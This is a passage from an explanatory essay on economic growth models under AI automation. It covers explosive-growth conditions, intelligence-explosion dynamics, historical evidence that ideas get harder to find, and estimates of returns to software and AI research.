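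The proof is difficult because capital and technology each appear in both growth equations. ChatGPT's proof replaces them with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Apart from wear, k then grows in proportion to a^(τ/β), and a grows in proportion to k^(f/(1−α)), so the growth of each depends only on the level of the other. The product of the two exponents is the strength of the loop. Combining the equations shows that a eventually grows at least as fast as C·a^η, where C is a positive constant and η (eta) is greater than 1 exactly when the loop strength is greater than 1. The rest of the argument is the same as for the single equation above. Wear cannot prevent the explosion, because investment eventually outgrows it.

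The same logic applies to an economy with several research sectors that improve one another's tools. Davidson and Halperin find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* that growth explodes if the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

### Intelligence that improves itself

The fourth example goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

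Aghion and colleagues translate this into their framework by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. An AI improves its own cognitive productivity, A, according to the equation dA/dt = A^(1+x). If x is positive, its intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But if production also needs physical tasks, as seems obvious, this raises output only a little unless the AI finds ways to make those tasks more productive too.

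They therefore let physical productivity improve at a speed proportional to intelligence raised to the power w, and state that productivity explodes along with intelligence whenever w is positive. Strictly, w must be at least as large as x for both to become infinite on the same date. If w is smaller, the AI becomes infinitely intelligent before it has had time to raise physical productivity by more than a finite amount.

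Suppose that x is 1, that intelligence reaches infinity in one year, and that physical productivity starts out improving by 2% a year with a fixed amount of capital and labour. If w is 0.5, physical productivity will be only 4% higher by the time intelligence becomes infinite. If w is 1, both become infinite on the same day, but physical productivity is still only 28% higher when intelligence has risen a millionfold. An explosion in intelligence could therefore be nearly over before it had much effect on the production of food or steel.

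### Tasks that stay human

The result for partial automation depends on σ being exactly 1. If σ is lower, people remain the bottleneck, so growth may accelerate while machines accumulate but then slows again. In that case, growth can explode only if automation continues until no essential human tasks remain. The examples take the extent of automation as given, but Trammell notes that if better technology leads to more automation of research, growth can explode for some parameter values.

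Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to expect full automation at some point. First, people keep inventing new kinds of work, but they have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of these abilities could do the new work too. Second, if a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount to build, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, even if robots never get cheaper. Both arguments depend on such machines being possible at some price.

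People may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Korinek's examples include childcare, sport and religious services. Demand for these would keep some people in work without necessarily holding back research, since research does not depend on this work.

### Harder ideas and physical limits

Ideas would still get harder to find even if research were fully automated. Aghion and colleagues compare discovery to fishing. AI may be a better fisherman, because it can absorb far more existing knowledge than any person can, but it does not add fish to the pond. If machines do all the research and τ is 1, the condition for an explosion becomes r > 1 − α, where r is the returns to research. With r at 0.32, α has to exceed 0.68, as in the calculation above. If automated research had returns of 0.6, an α just above 0.4 would be enough.

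Research may also have a maximum speed. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which each added researcher helps less than the last, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another. Technology in these models cannot grow faster than a certain rate, and automating research only brings technological growth closer to that limit. If machines also made all the goods, output would still undergo a Type I explosion, as in the first example.

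Natural laws can also prevent explosive growth by limiting some essential tasks, whoever performs them. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. The fastest computer of 2016 performed more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as the Colossus machine of 1943. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into useful work. If σ is below 1, output still depends on tasks like generating power, even with infinite productivity in computing. Economic growth has not accelerated over the decades of great improvement in computers, which is consistent with this view.

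Natural resources could hold back growth in a similar way. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work but need land, which receives 5% of income. If the elasticity of substitution σ between land and the other inputs is 1 and technology improves at a constant rate g, growth does not explode. Output grows at a rate of g/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. As automation raises α from about a third to 95%, output growth rises from 1.5g to 20g, which is 20% a year if technology improves by 1% a year.

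This calculation assumes that only people do research. If machines also do research, the last row of the table above applies, and growth becomes explosive once machines do 16% of research tasks, even with β at 3.1. A small resource share therefore does little to prevent explosive growth as long as σ is 1.

If other inputs cannot replace resources that easily, resources eventually become the bottleneck, and output can grow only as fast as people or machines learn to get more out of them. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, because resources account for less than 5% of income today. Humanity also uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Energy use would take more than 400 years to match the sunlight if it grew 2% a year, but less than 50 if it grew 20%.

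### Whether people would keep investing

In all these examples, people invest a constant share of output. In *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Benzell (2023) considers this assumption the main weakness of the analysis. In the models Benzell prefers, people save part of their wages when young and spend the savings in retirement. Automation moves income from young workers, who save, to old owners of capital, who spend, so investment falls. In some cases, later generations end up poorer than they would have been without the new machines.

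A one-time fall in saving would only delay the acceleration. In the first example, growth depends on s·A, so if people halved the share they invest, growth in technology would offset this in 35 years. To prevent acceleration permanently, they would have to halve the share again every 35 years.

Trammell and Korinek argue that investors would not cut their saving enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on capital rises along with A. Their argument uses the standard equation for how people spread consumption over time. Someone who can turn one dollar today into R dollars later will plan to consume R^(1/η) times as much later, less an adjustment for impatience, where η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If η is 2 and waiting multiplies money 10,000-fold, they will plan to consume about 100 times as much. As R grows faster than exponentially, so does planned consumption,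 and investors must save enough to pay for it. Falling saving can stop the acceleration only if η rises without bound, and quickly enough, as people get richer.

This is a good answer for investors who plan far ahead, but it does not fully answer Benzell. In those models, retired owners spend their capital and young people cannot invest more than their wages, so if wages stagnated, capital would too. Explosive growth would then depend on owners who keep reinvesting, such as families that leave money to their heirs, companies or governments. A small number of them might be enough, because their wealth would compound until they owned most of the capital.

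### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equations, every improvement speeds up the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to train the new AI model or build the new factory first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studied the effect of this delay when AI systems help to develop better AI systems. He calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time.

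If every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so AI capability cannot become infinite by that date. The same reasoning rules out a Type II explosion in an economy where machines need a minimum time to build other machines.

Such a delay can leave most of the path almost unchanged. In the earlier table, growth starts at 2% and becomes infinite after 100 years. If improvements take effect only once a year, growth reaches 200% a year after about 105 years instead of 99, and exceeds 2,000% three years later. It keeps rising forever but never becomes infinite, so the Type II explosion becomes a Type I explosion.

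For a singularity, the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. But the rounds can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time has no limit.

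Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing the next technology for printing computer chips can take decades. The faster kinds of improvement soon run out if the parts that are slow to improve stay the same.

He considers it plausible that AI capability will first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, and that growth will then accelerate as machines take over and shorten each round. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth would be steady again at a much higher rate, provided that each round still adds a fixed percentage. Finally, capability would level off. Although growth would accelerate only for a limited time, progress could still be dangerously fast. Even without an explosion, AI research running at ten times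 its normal speed would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

### What an infinite result means

Hardly anyone who works with these models expects any quantity to become infinite. Trammell writes that objections on grounds of physical impossibility "miss the point", because exponential growth cannot go on forever either, and economists routinely use it. A singularity in a model means that the feedback is strong enough to keep raising the growth rate for as long as the equations hold, but it doesn't show when they will stop holding.

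Trammell and Korinek cite work by the economist Michael Kremer, who used nearly the same equations to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. In his feedback loop, people took the place of machines: better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the acceleration ended in the late 19th century with the demographic transition, when higher output stopped leading to larger populations. The economy was still far from any physical limit at that point. On this account, automation could restore the loop, because higher output does lead to more machines.

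Any of several limits could end a new acceleration. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, available training data and intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. These limits could be very far apart, and the models cannot show which one AI would reach first.

Measurements also can't settle in advance whether growth will explode. Ord points out that the outcome depends on returns at levels of technology that nobody has reached yet. Even if β is below 1 today, it could rise later. Accelerating growth doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, either. If an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would never become infinite.

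Some quantities can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. This time becomes infinite when the machine is perfectly reliable, but the machine still does only the same task.

GDP may fail to capture explosive growth. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending, as Trammell explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). If people spent 95% of their income on services whose quantity stayed constant, and the quantity of everything else doubled every year, GDP would grow by only 5% a year. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell argues that technological progress could become many orders of magnitude faster with little change in GDP growth.

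## Historical evidence that ideas get harder to find

The β of 3.1 in the earlier examples comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the speed of progress with the amount of research behind it, for the US economy as a whole and for particular products, diseases and firms. In nearly every case, research effort rose a great deal while progress kept the same pace or slowed. How much this matters for automation depends on why it happened, because some of the possible causes would affect machines as much as people and others would not.

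### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers, or g/S. In Romer's model, where φ = 1, this ratio is constant. In Jones's version with λ = 1, it equals θ/A^β, so it falls by about β% when technology improves by 1%. Dividing the yearly percentage fall in research productivity by the yearly percentage growth of technology therefore gives β.

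Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research by the average pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could hire at that pay. A head count of researchers would leave out their equipment and ignore differences in skill. If a laboratory's budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million while the average salary doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, it has 2,000 effective researchers both times. Adjusting the budget only for consumer prices would count part of the rise in salaries as extra research and exaggerate the growth in effort.

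For the whole economy, research spending is investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes research and development and software. Progress is growth in total factor productivity, averaged over each decade. Between the 1930s and the early 21st century, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 14 years. Since technology improved by an average of 1.6% a year, β is 5.1/1.6, which comes to 3.1 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

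| What researchers tried to improve | Period | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1930–2015 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.8 |
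| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity within individual products to test the rival explanation that researchers have only spread out over a growing number of products. If so, productivity within each product should have held steady.

Research productivity has fallen steeply in semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of more than 35 companies, weighted by how many of each company's patents concern semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

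The crop results are more mixed. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Clancy, an economist who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, notes that research on breeding and engineering better corn and soybean plants grew more than 20-fold, or 6-fold if research on pesticides and fertilisers is included, yet yields did not grow any faster. For cotton and wheat, research effort hardly changed for long periods. By the broader measure, research productivity in cotton rose by 1.3% a year.

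One measure of output in medical research is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that research effort in the drug industry rose 9-fold from 1970. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall by 2014. Because a count of drugs gives minor and major remedies the same weight, the main analysis instead uses the years of life gained as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the gain was just over one year, although research productivity against cancer had been rising in the decade before 1985.

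The evidence from firms is the weakest. A firm's sales can grow because it takes customers from a rival, and firms often go public just after a success that they will not repeat. The estimated fall in research productivity also depends heavily on how a firm's growth is measured, from 4.5% a year using sales per worker to 14.5% using employment.

### Why chips have the smallest β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy. This is because β measures how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress, not per year. Each doubling of the number of transistors raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 15%, but there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so the effort needed per doubling rose more than 18-fold. In the economy as a whole, technology went through fewer than two doublings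 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, but each doubling raised the effort needed for further growth almost ninefold.

A 1% increase in research effort eventually yields about 5% more transistors per chip but only 0.32% more productivity in the economy. These percentages are the returns to research, r, and they are less comparable than they look because β depends on the unit of progress. When engineers halve the width of the lines on a chip, four times as many transistors fit on it. Measured by the fineness of the lines, progress was half as fast, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Anyone using the chip value in a growth model first has to decide how much a doubling of transistors is worth to the people or machines that use the chips.

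Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth, a demanding standard, as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The objection has some force for chips. With β at 0.2, φ is 0.8, so each researcher adds far more transistors to a chip than a researcher did in 1971, and ideas get harder to find only in the percentage sense. For the whole economy, φ is −2.1, so each researcher adds less to productivity even in absolute terms, and ideas are getting harder to find by either benchmark.

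Growth can continue even when β is positive, as long as research effort keeps growing. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay posted for comment, argues that readers from outside economics have often misread the paper as implying that growth must stop.

### Two reasons why ideas might get harder

The simplest explanation is that people find the easy things first. The economist Samuel Kortum modelled this in 1997 by treating research as a series of random draws. Each draw produces a new technique, which is useful only if it is better than all earlier ones. After 1,000 draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 1,001, and after a million it is about 1 in a million, so researchers need more and more draws for each improvement.

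In this model β depends on how rare very good techniques are. A β of 3.1 means that about one in nine of the undiscovered techniques that beat the current best is at least twice as good. For chips, where β is 0.2, the share would be 87%, which is hard to believe. The low β more likely reflects engineers using better computers to design the next chips, which offset much of the growing difficulty. Any measured β is net of the help researchers got from earlier discoveries.

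The other explanation is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. Benjamin Jones made this argument in 2009 and called the problem the burden of knowledge. He found that US inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent, working in larger teams and switching fields less often. People respond by studying longer and specialising, and specialists need colleagues to cover what they do not know.

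Starting later cannot by itself explain much of the fall in research productivity. A researcher who starts five years later in a 40-year career loses an eighth of it, while research productivity in the US fell 41-fold. If the burden of knowledge accounts for a large part of the fall, it must do so mainly through narrow expertise and the effort of coordinating teams, which are both much harder to measure than age.

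The distinction matters for automation because AI could relieve the burden of knowledge but cannot restore the supply of easy discoveries, whose depletion Aghion and colleagues compare to fishing. If the burden accounted for half of the measured β, machines would face a β of about 1.55. It would have to account for more than two thirds for β to fall below 1, at which point research done entirely by machines could produce explosive growth even if people still made the goods.

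Data on human researchers could help distinguish the two explanations. If the easy finds are running out, even fully trained specialists should need more attempts per success than their predecessors did, such as testing more compounds for each approved drug or growing more trial plants for each new variety of wheat. If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, attempts per success should stay about the same while training times and teams grow. Both explanations predict that young fields should be more productive than old ones, because young fields have less to learn and more easy finds left, so comparing fields by age would not settle the matter.

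A cleaner test would be to give the same AI system problems from successive stages of a field's history, along with everything known at each stage, and count the experiments it needs for each 1% improvement. If the number rose as steeply as it did for people, the problems themselves would be the cause. However, if the system was trained on recent text, its training data would already include many of the answers.

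### More products instead of harder ideas

Some economists accept that research has grown enormously without speeding up growth, but they deny that technology as a whole is getting harder to improve. In second-wave endogenous growth models, as in Romer's model, a constant number of researchers can improve any one product at a constant percentage rate forever. When population grows, entrepreneurs create more products, because each entrepreneur needs a monopoly on a product to recover the cost of developing it. So the number of researchers per product stays the same, as does each product's rate of improvement.

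Falling research productivity in chips and corn contradicts the simplest version of this story, but Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks it did not settle the debate. He cites a 2025 paper by Aghion and co-authors, who point out that entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Research would then show diminishing returns on every product but not overall. Studies that follow one product for 40 years cannot detect this because they leave out whatever replaced it.

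Trammell guesses that growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the decline in progress per unit of research effort. He also found that the second-wave models, taken literally, have the strange implication that an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time by shrinking its range of products fast enough. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and each product improves by 2% a year. If society dropped 90 of the products, the other ten would have 100 researchers each and improve by 20% a year. A single remaining product would improve by 200% a year. Almost all of these models also assume that enough of the old goods can make up for a lack of new ones, so people would soon be better off with fewer products.

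If that were true, any country or large firm could have become extremely rich by concentrating its research. Trammell sees two possible responses, with very different implications for automation.

The first way to avoid the problem is to assume that adding researchers to a product soon stops helping. The economist Alwyn Young's 1998 model, the earliest of the second wave, does this. In an extreme version, the production of a given good can improve only at some maximum speed, however many researchers work on it. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. With such a limit, even full automation would produce at most a Type I explosion, as in the earlier models where research has a maximum speed.

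The second response is to accept the implication and conclude that the economy has wasted most of its research on trivial variety. Automated researchers could then cause extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products. They would not need to build anything, or to be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

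Other explanations are institutional. Trammell mentions a model by Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos in which greater research capacity comes with more effort to capture existing profits, and entrepreneur Patrick Collison's view that red tape and cultural change have made researchers less productive. If either is right, part of the measured β does not reflect how many good ideas are left. Automating research would not necessarily remove these obstacles, since a drug that an AI system designed in a day would still have to wait for regulatory approval.

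### Less able researchers

A profession that expands quickly may also have to accept less talented people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of the workforce in research roughly tripled.

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings, because nobody records it directly. In surveys that follow the same graduates over time, researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed. If the researchers closest to leaving are the least productive, the people who join when the profession expands are probably below average too. The spread of earnings among researchers has also widened since 1960, as one would expect if the profession now includes a broader range of talent. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline in average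 ability to the expansion of college education. Graduates' choices between research and other jobs slightly offset the decline, because researchers became a smaller share of all graduates.

This kind of decline ends when the share of people in research stops rising, so it should not count towards permanent diminishing returns. Ekerdt and Wu separate the two and find that semi-endogenous models then predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. In Jones's 1995 model, this raises predicted annual growth by half a percentage point.

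Ekerdt and Wu (2026) provide further evidence in a supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They compared scores on a US military aptitude test for two groups of Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Future scientists and engineers in the younger group had lower and more widely spread scores, while the scores of other workers showed no such change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and team size. Ekerdt and Wu caution that this gap could also arise because the later inventors had less experience, or gained less from it because of the burden of knowledge.

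It is less clear how much this would lower the β of 3.1. If β fell in the same proportion as predicted growth rises, it would be about 1.7. But a 49% fall in ability over 57 years is 1.2% a year, and subtracting that from the 5.1% yearly fall in research productivity leaves a β of about 2.4. Bloom and colleagues had already made nearly the same correction. They worried that the graduate pay they used understated the rise in the price of constant talent, and when they added one percentage point to yearly pay growth, β was 2.5. All of these values are well above 1.

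Adding AI researchers need not lower their average quality, because the millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. So returns could be higher for AI researchers than the human record suggests. But identical copies may be more likely than different people to try the same thing, which would lower λ and therefore r.

### Doubts about the measurements

The figures for research effort may omit a lot of early research. In the 1930s, many inventions came from workshops and individuals whose work never appeared in a research budget, whereas large laboratories with full accounts do much of the work today. If the records omitted half of all research in the 1930s and none today, effort grew 11.5-fold instead of 23-fold, and β falls from 3.1 to about 2.5. β would fall to 1 only if the early records omitted more than 90% of all research. That share seems too high, although the true share is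 unknown.

Because ideas cross borders, Bloom and colleagues also counted researchers outside the United States. The number of researchers in the rich countries of the OECD rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With these broader counts, research productivity falls by about as much as in the main estimate, or more.

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of ideas, too, because it also reflects recessions, badly run firms and statistical errors. Much research has goals other than productivity, such as longer lives, weapons or cleaner air. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of productivity growth every year since the 1930s, because they undervalued new and better goods, β would be about 1.8. If they had missed that much only in recent years, growth would not have slowed at all, but β would still be above 2 because research effort grew 23-fold.

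In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) use agricultural data, including new evidence on wheat varieties, to challenge the conclusions of Bloom and colleagues. Two features of farm research make crop figures difficult to interpret. First, breeders need years to develop a variety and farmers take years more to adopt it, so current yields reflect old research. While research grows steadily, a constant delay changes the level of measured productivity but not its trend, but it can make the trend misleading when research speeds up or slows down. Second, pests and diseases evolve, so some research only prevents yields from falling, and the usual measures don't count the losses it prevents.

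None of these corrections alone brings the economy-wide β below 1, but several could apply at once. Less able researchers, unrecorded early research and missed productivity growth would all lower the estimate, and together they could bring it close to 1. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of β.

### Applying the human record to machines

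All of these data come from human researchers, whose numbers grew by a few percent a year. With such steady growth, we can estimate the ratio r = λ/β but learn almost nothing about λ and β separately. This limits what we can conclude about machines, even if every measurement is right. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. The next table shows what their data for the whole economy imply with other values of λ.

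| λ | Implied β | Returns to research (r) | Immediate effect on growth if effort rose 23-fold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 23 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 10.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 4.8 times |

The returns to research hardly change, so the historical record is a reasonable guide to how much technology a given amount of extra research would eventually produce. It is a poor guide to how quickly that technology would arrive. People took about 70 years to increase research effort 23-fold, and if machines did so in two years, the speed of progress would depend mainly on λ.

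The record also covers a narrow range of technology levels. US technology improved a little more than threefold over the period, and an economy undergoing a growth explosion would far exceed that within years. Chip research went through many doublings, and β stayed low throughout, but chips are a single, unusually successful product. An average over the whole economy may be just as misleading if machines take over research in some fields long before others.

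Economists can't tell from the history of human research how much of β is due to the researchers and how much to the problems. To estimate λ and β separately, they need fields in which research effort rose or fell suddenly, or in which similar problems received very different amounts of effort. National data seldom contain such cases, and some of the best candidates are in software.

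## Estimates of diminishing returns in software and AI research

Software offers better data on research than most industries because programmers can measure how much computing a new version saves. Software also matters more for automation than its share of the economy suggests. AI systems are software, so if they take over software research, every improvement lets the same computers do more research.

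### When software research sustains itself

Suppose that AI does all software research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S then equals k·A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the growth equation gives

g = θ·S^λ / A^β = θ·(k·A)^λ / A^β

g = θ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, and fades if r < 1. In the earlier model of the whole economy, r only had to exceed 1 − α, because better technology also led to more machines. Here the number of machines is fixed, so all the feedback has to come from better software.

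Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such systems. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one takes.

| Doubling | Papers needed (tripling each time) | Time taken | Papers needed (rising by half each time) | Time taken |
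|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

In the first case, r is about 0.6 and progress slows down. In the second case, r is about 1.7 and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Early growth changes only gradually as r crosses 1. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, then take 14 months if r is 0.9 and 8 months if r is 1.1. Even if r is 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year. An estimate of r close to 1 therefore doesn't settle the long-run outcome, but it is fairly informative about the first year or two.

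### Chess engines and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program, between 2013 and 2024. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength into savings in computing, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. The best fit has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For chess, r is probably below 1, but a value slightly above 1 would also fit the data.

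A common shortcut for estimating r is to assume a balanced growth path, where r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. If r is really 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Most of the observed growth would then have been temporary, and the shortcut's estimate of r would be too high because it includes that growth.

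For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average speed of progress over several years. They combined this average with the number of people publishing papers in each field and with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
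| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, so even one growth rate per field narrowed the range greatly. However, one growth rate cannot show whether the model fits. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues took a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware, and converted it into a doubling every two years by analogy with Moore's law.

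For computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.4, which is hard to believe because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, lists earlier studies of other kinds of research, which mostly put this exponent between 0.1 and 0.85.

All such estimates are difficult because research effort and technology both tend to rise steadily, so they correlate whether or not one causes the other. In the US productivity data behind the β of 3.1, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 yearly observations only about as informative as three for telling λ and β apart. By the usual statistical standards, they cannot rule out that measured research had no effect on productivity. They could rule this out for chess, where effort and progress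 moved together less closely.

Research effort is also hard to define. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the best engines, or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower count grows much faster because it starts near zero, so it gives a lower estimate of r for the same progress.

Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for computer vision and concludes that r is probably above 1. That estimate concerns the computing needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Forethought's best guess is that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, although the evidence on running costs also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

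### Returns at frontier laboratories

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for language models in two ways. The first measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, and its central estimate was above 1 and higher than the one for computer vision. But this count misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe a lot to work on computer vision.

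Their second method uses the staff and computing power of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the computing needed to train a model of given ability fell to about a third each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill weight the inputs by their shares of research spending, about two thirds for computing and one third for staff. On a balanced growth path, these figures give

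r = 1.1 / (⅔·1.3 + ⅓·0.85) ≈ 0.96

This leaves out research done elsewhere, including the university research that OpenAI's staff build on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use similar figures to estimate an r of about 1, assuming that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. They note that one input has recently grown much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If this input already accounted for much of the research effort, the same progress would imply a lower r.

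If r is 1, research effort has to triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate after efficiency has tripled. Until AI does all the research, better software may not raise research effort by that much. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to keep up the pace. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025, based on AI engineers' own reports of how much faster they work. They consider those reports exaggerated but think the gain per point is rising.

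*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better software helps research. It lets AI do more research per computer, and it reduces the number of tasks that still need people. Only the first matters in the algebra above, where AI already does every task. Suppose instead that each 1% improvement in software shrinks the human share of tasks by μ%. By the earlier formula for automation with plentiful machines, effective research then rises by μ/(1 − σ)%. If σ is 0.5, the human share has to shrink at least half as fast as software improves, or the tasks that still need people will hold back the feedback.

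### How fast AI software improves

The value of 0.96 assumes threefold progress a year, but estimates of that speed vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated a factor of three for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate of 3.5 for all of training, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho raised his best guess to 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a blog post from December 2025, suggests an even higher figure.

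These estimates differ partly in what they cover. The factor of three excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Much recent progress has come from this stage, but companies publish too little about it for anyone to measure a trend.

The methods also have weaknesses. One method tracks the least computing needed to reach a chosen level of ability. Only a few AI models usually qualify, so a single unusual one can produce an absurd result, such as 30,000-fold progress a year. Another method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho used this method and assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. According to Ho, Whitfill has shown that without this assumption progress could be as much as nine times slower.

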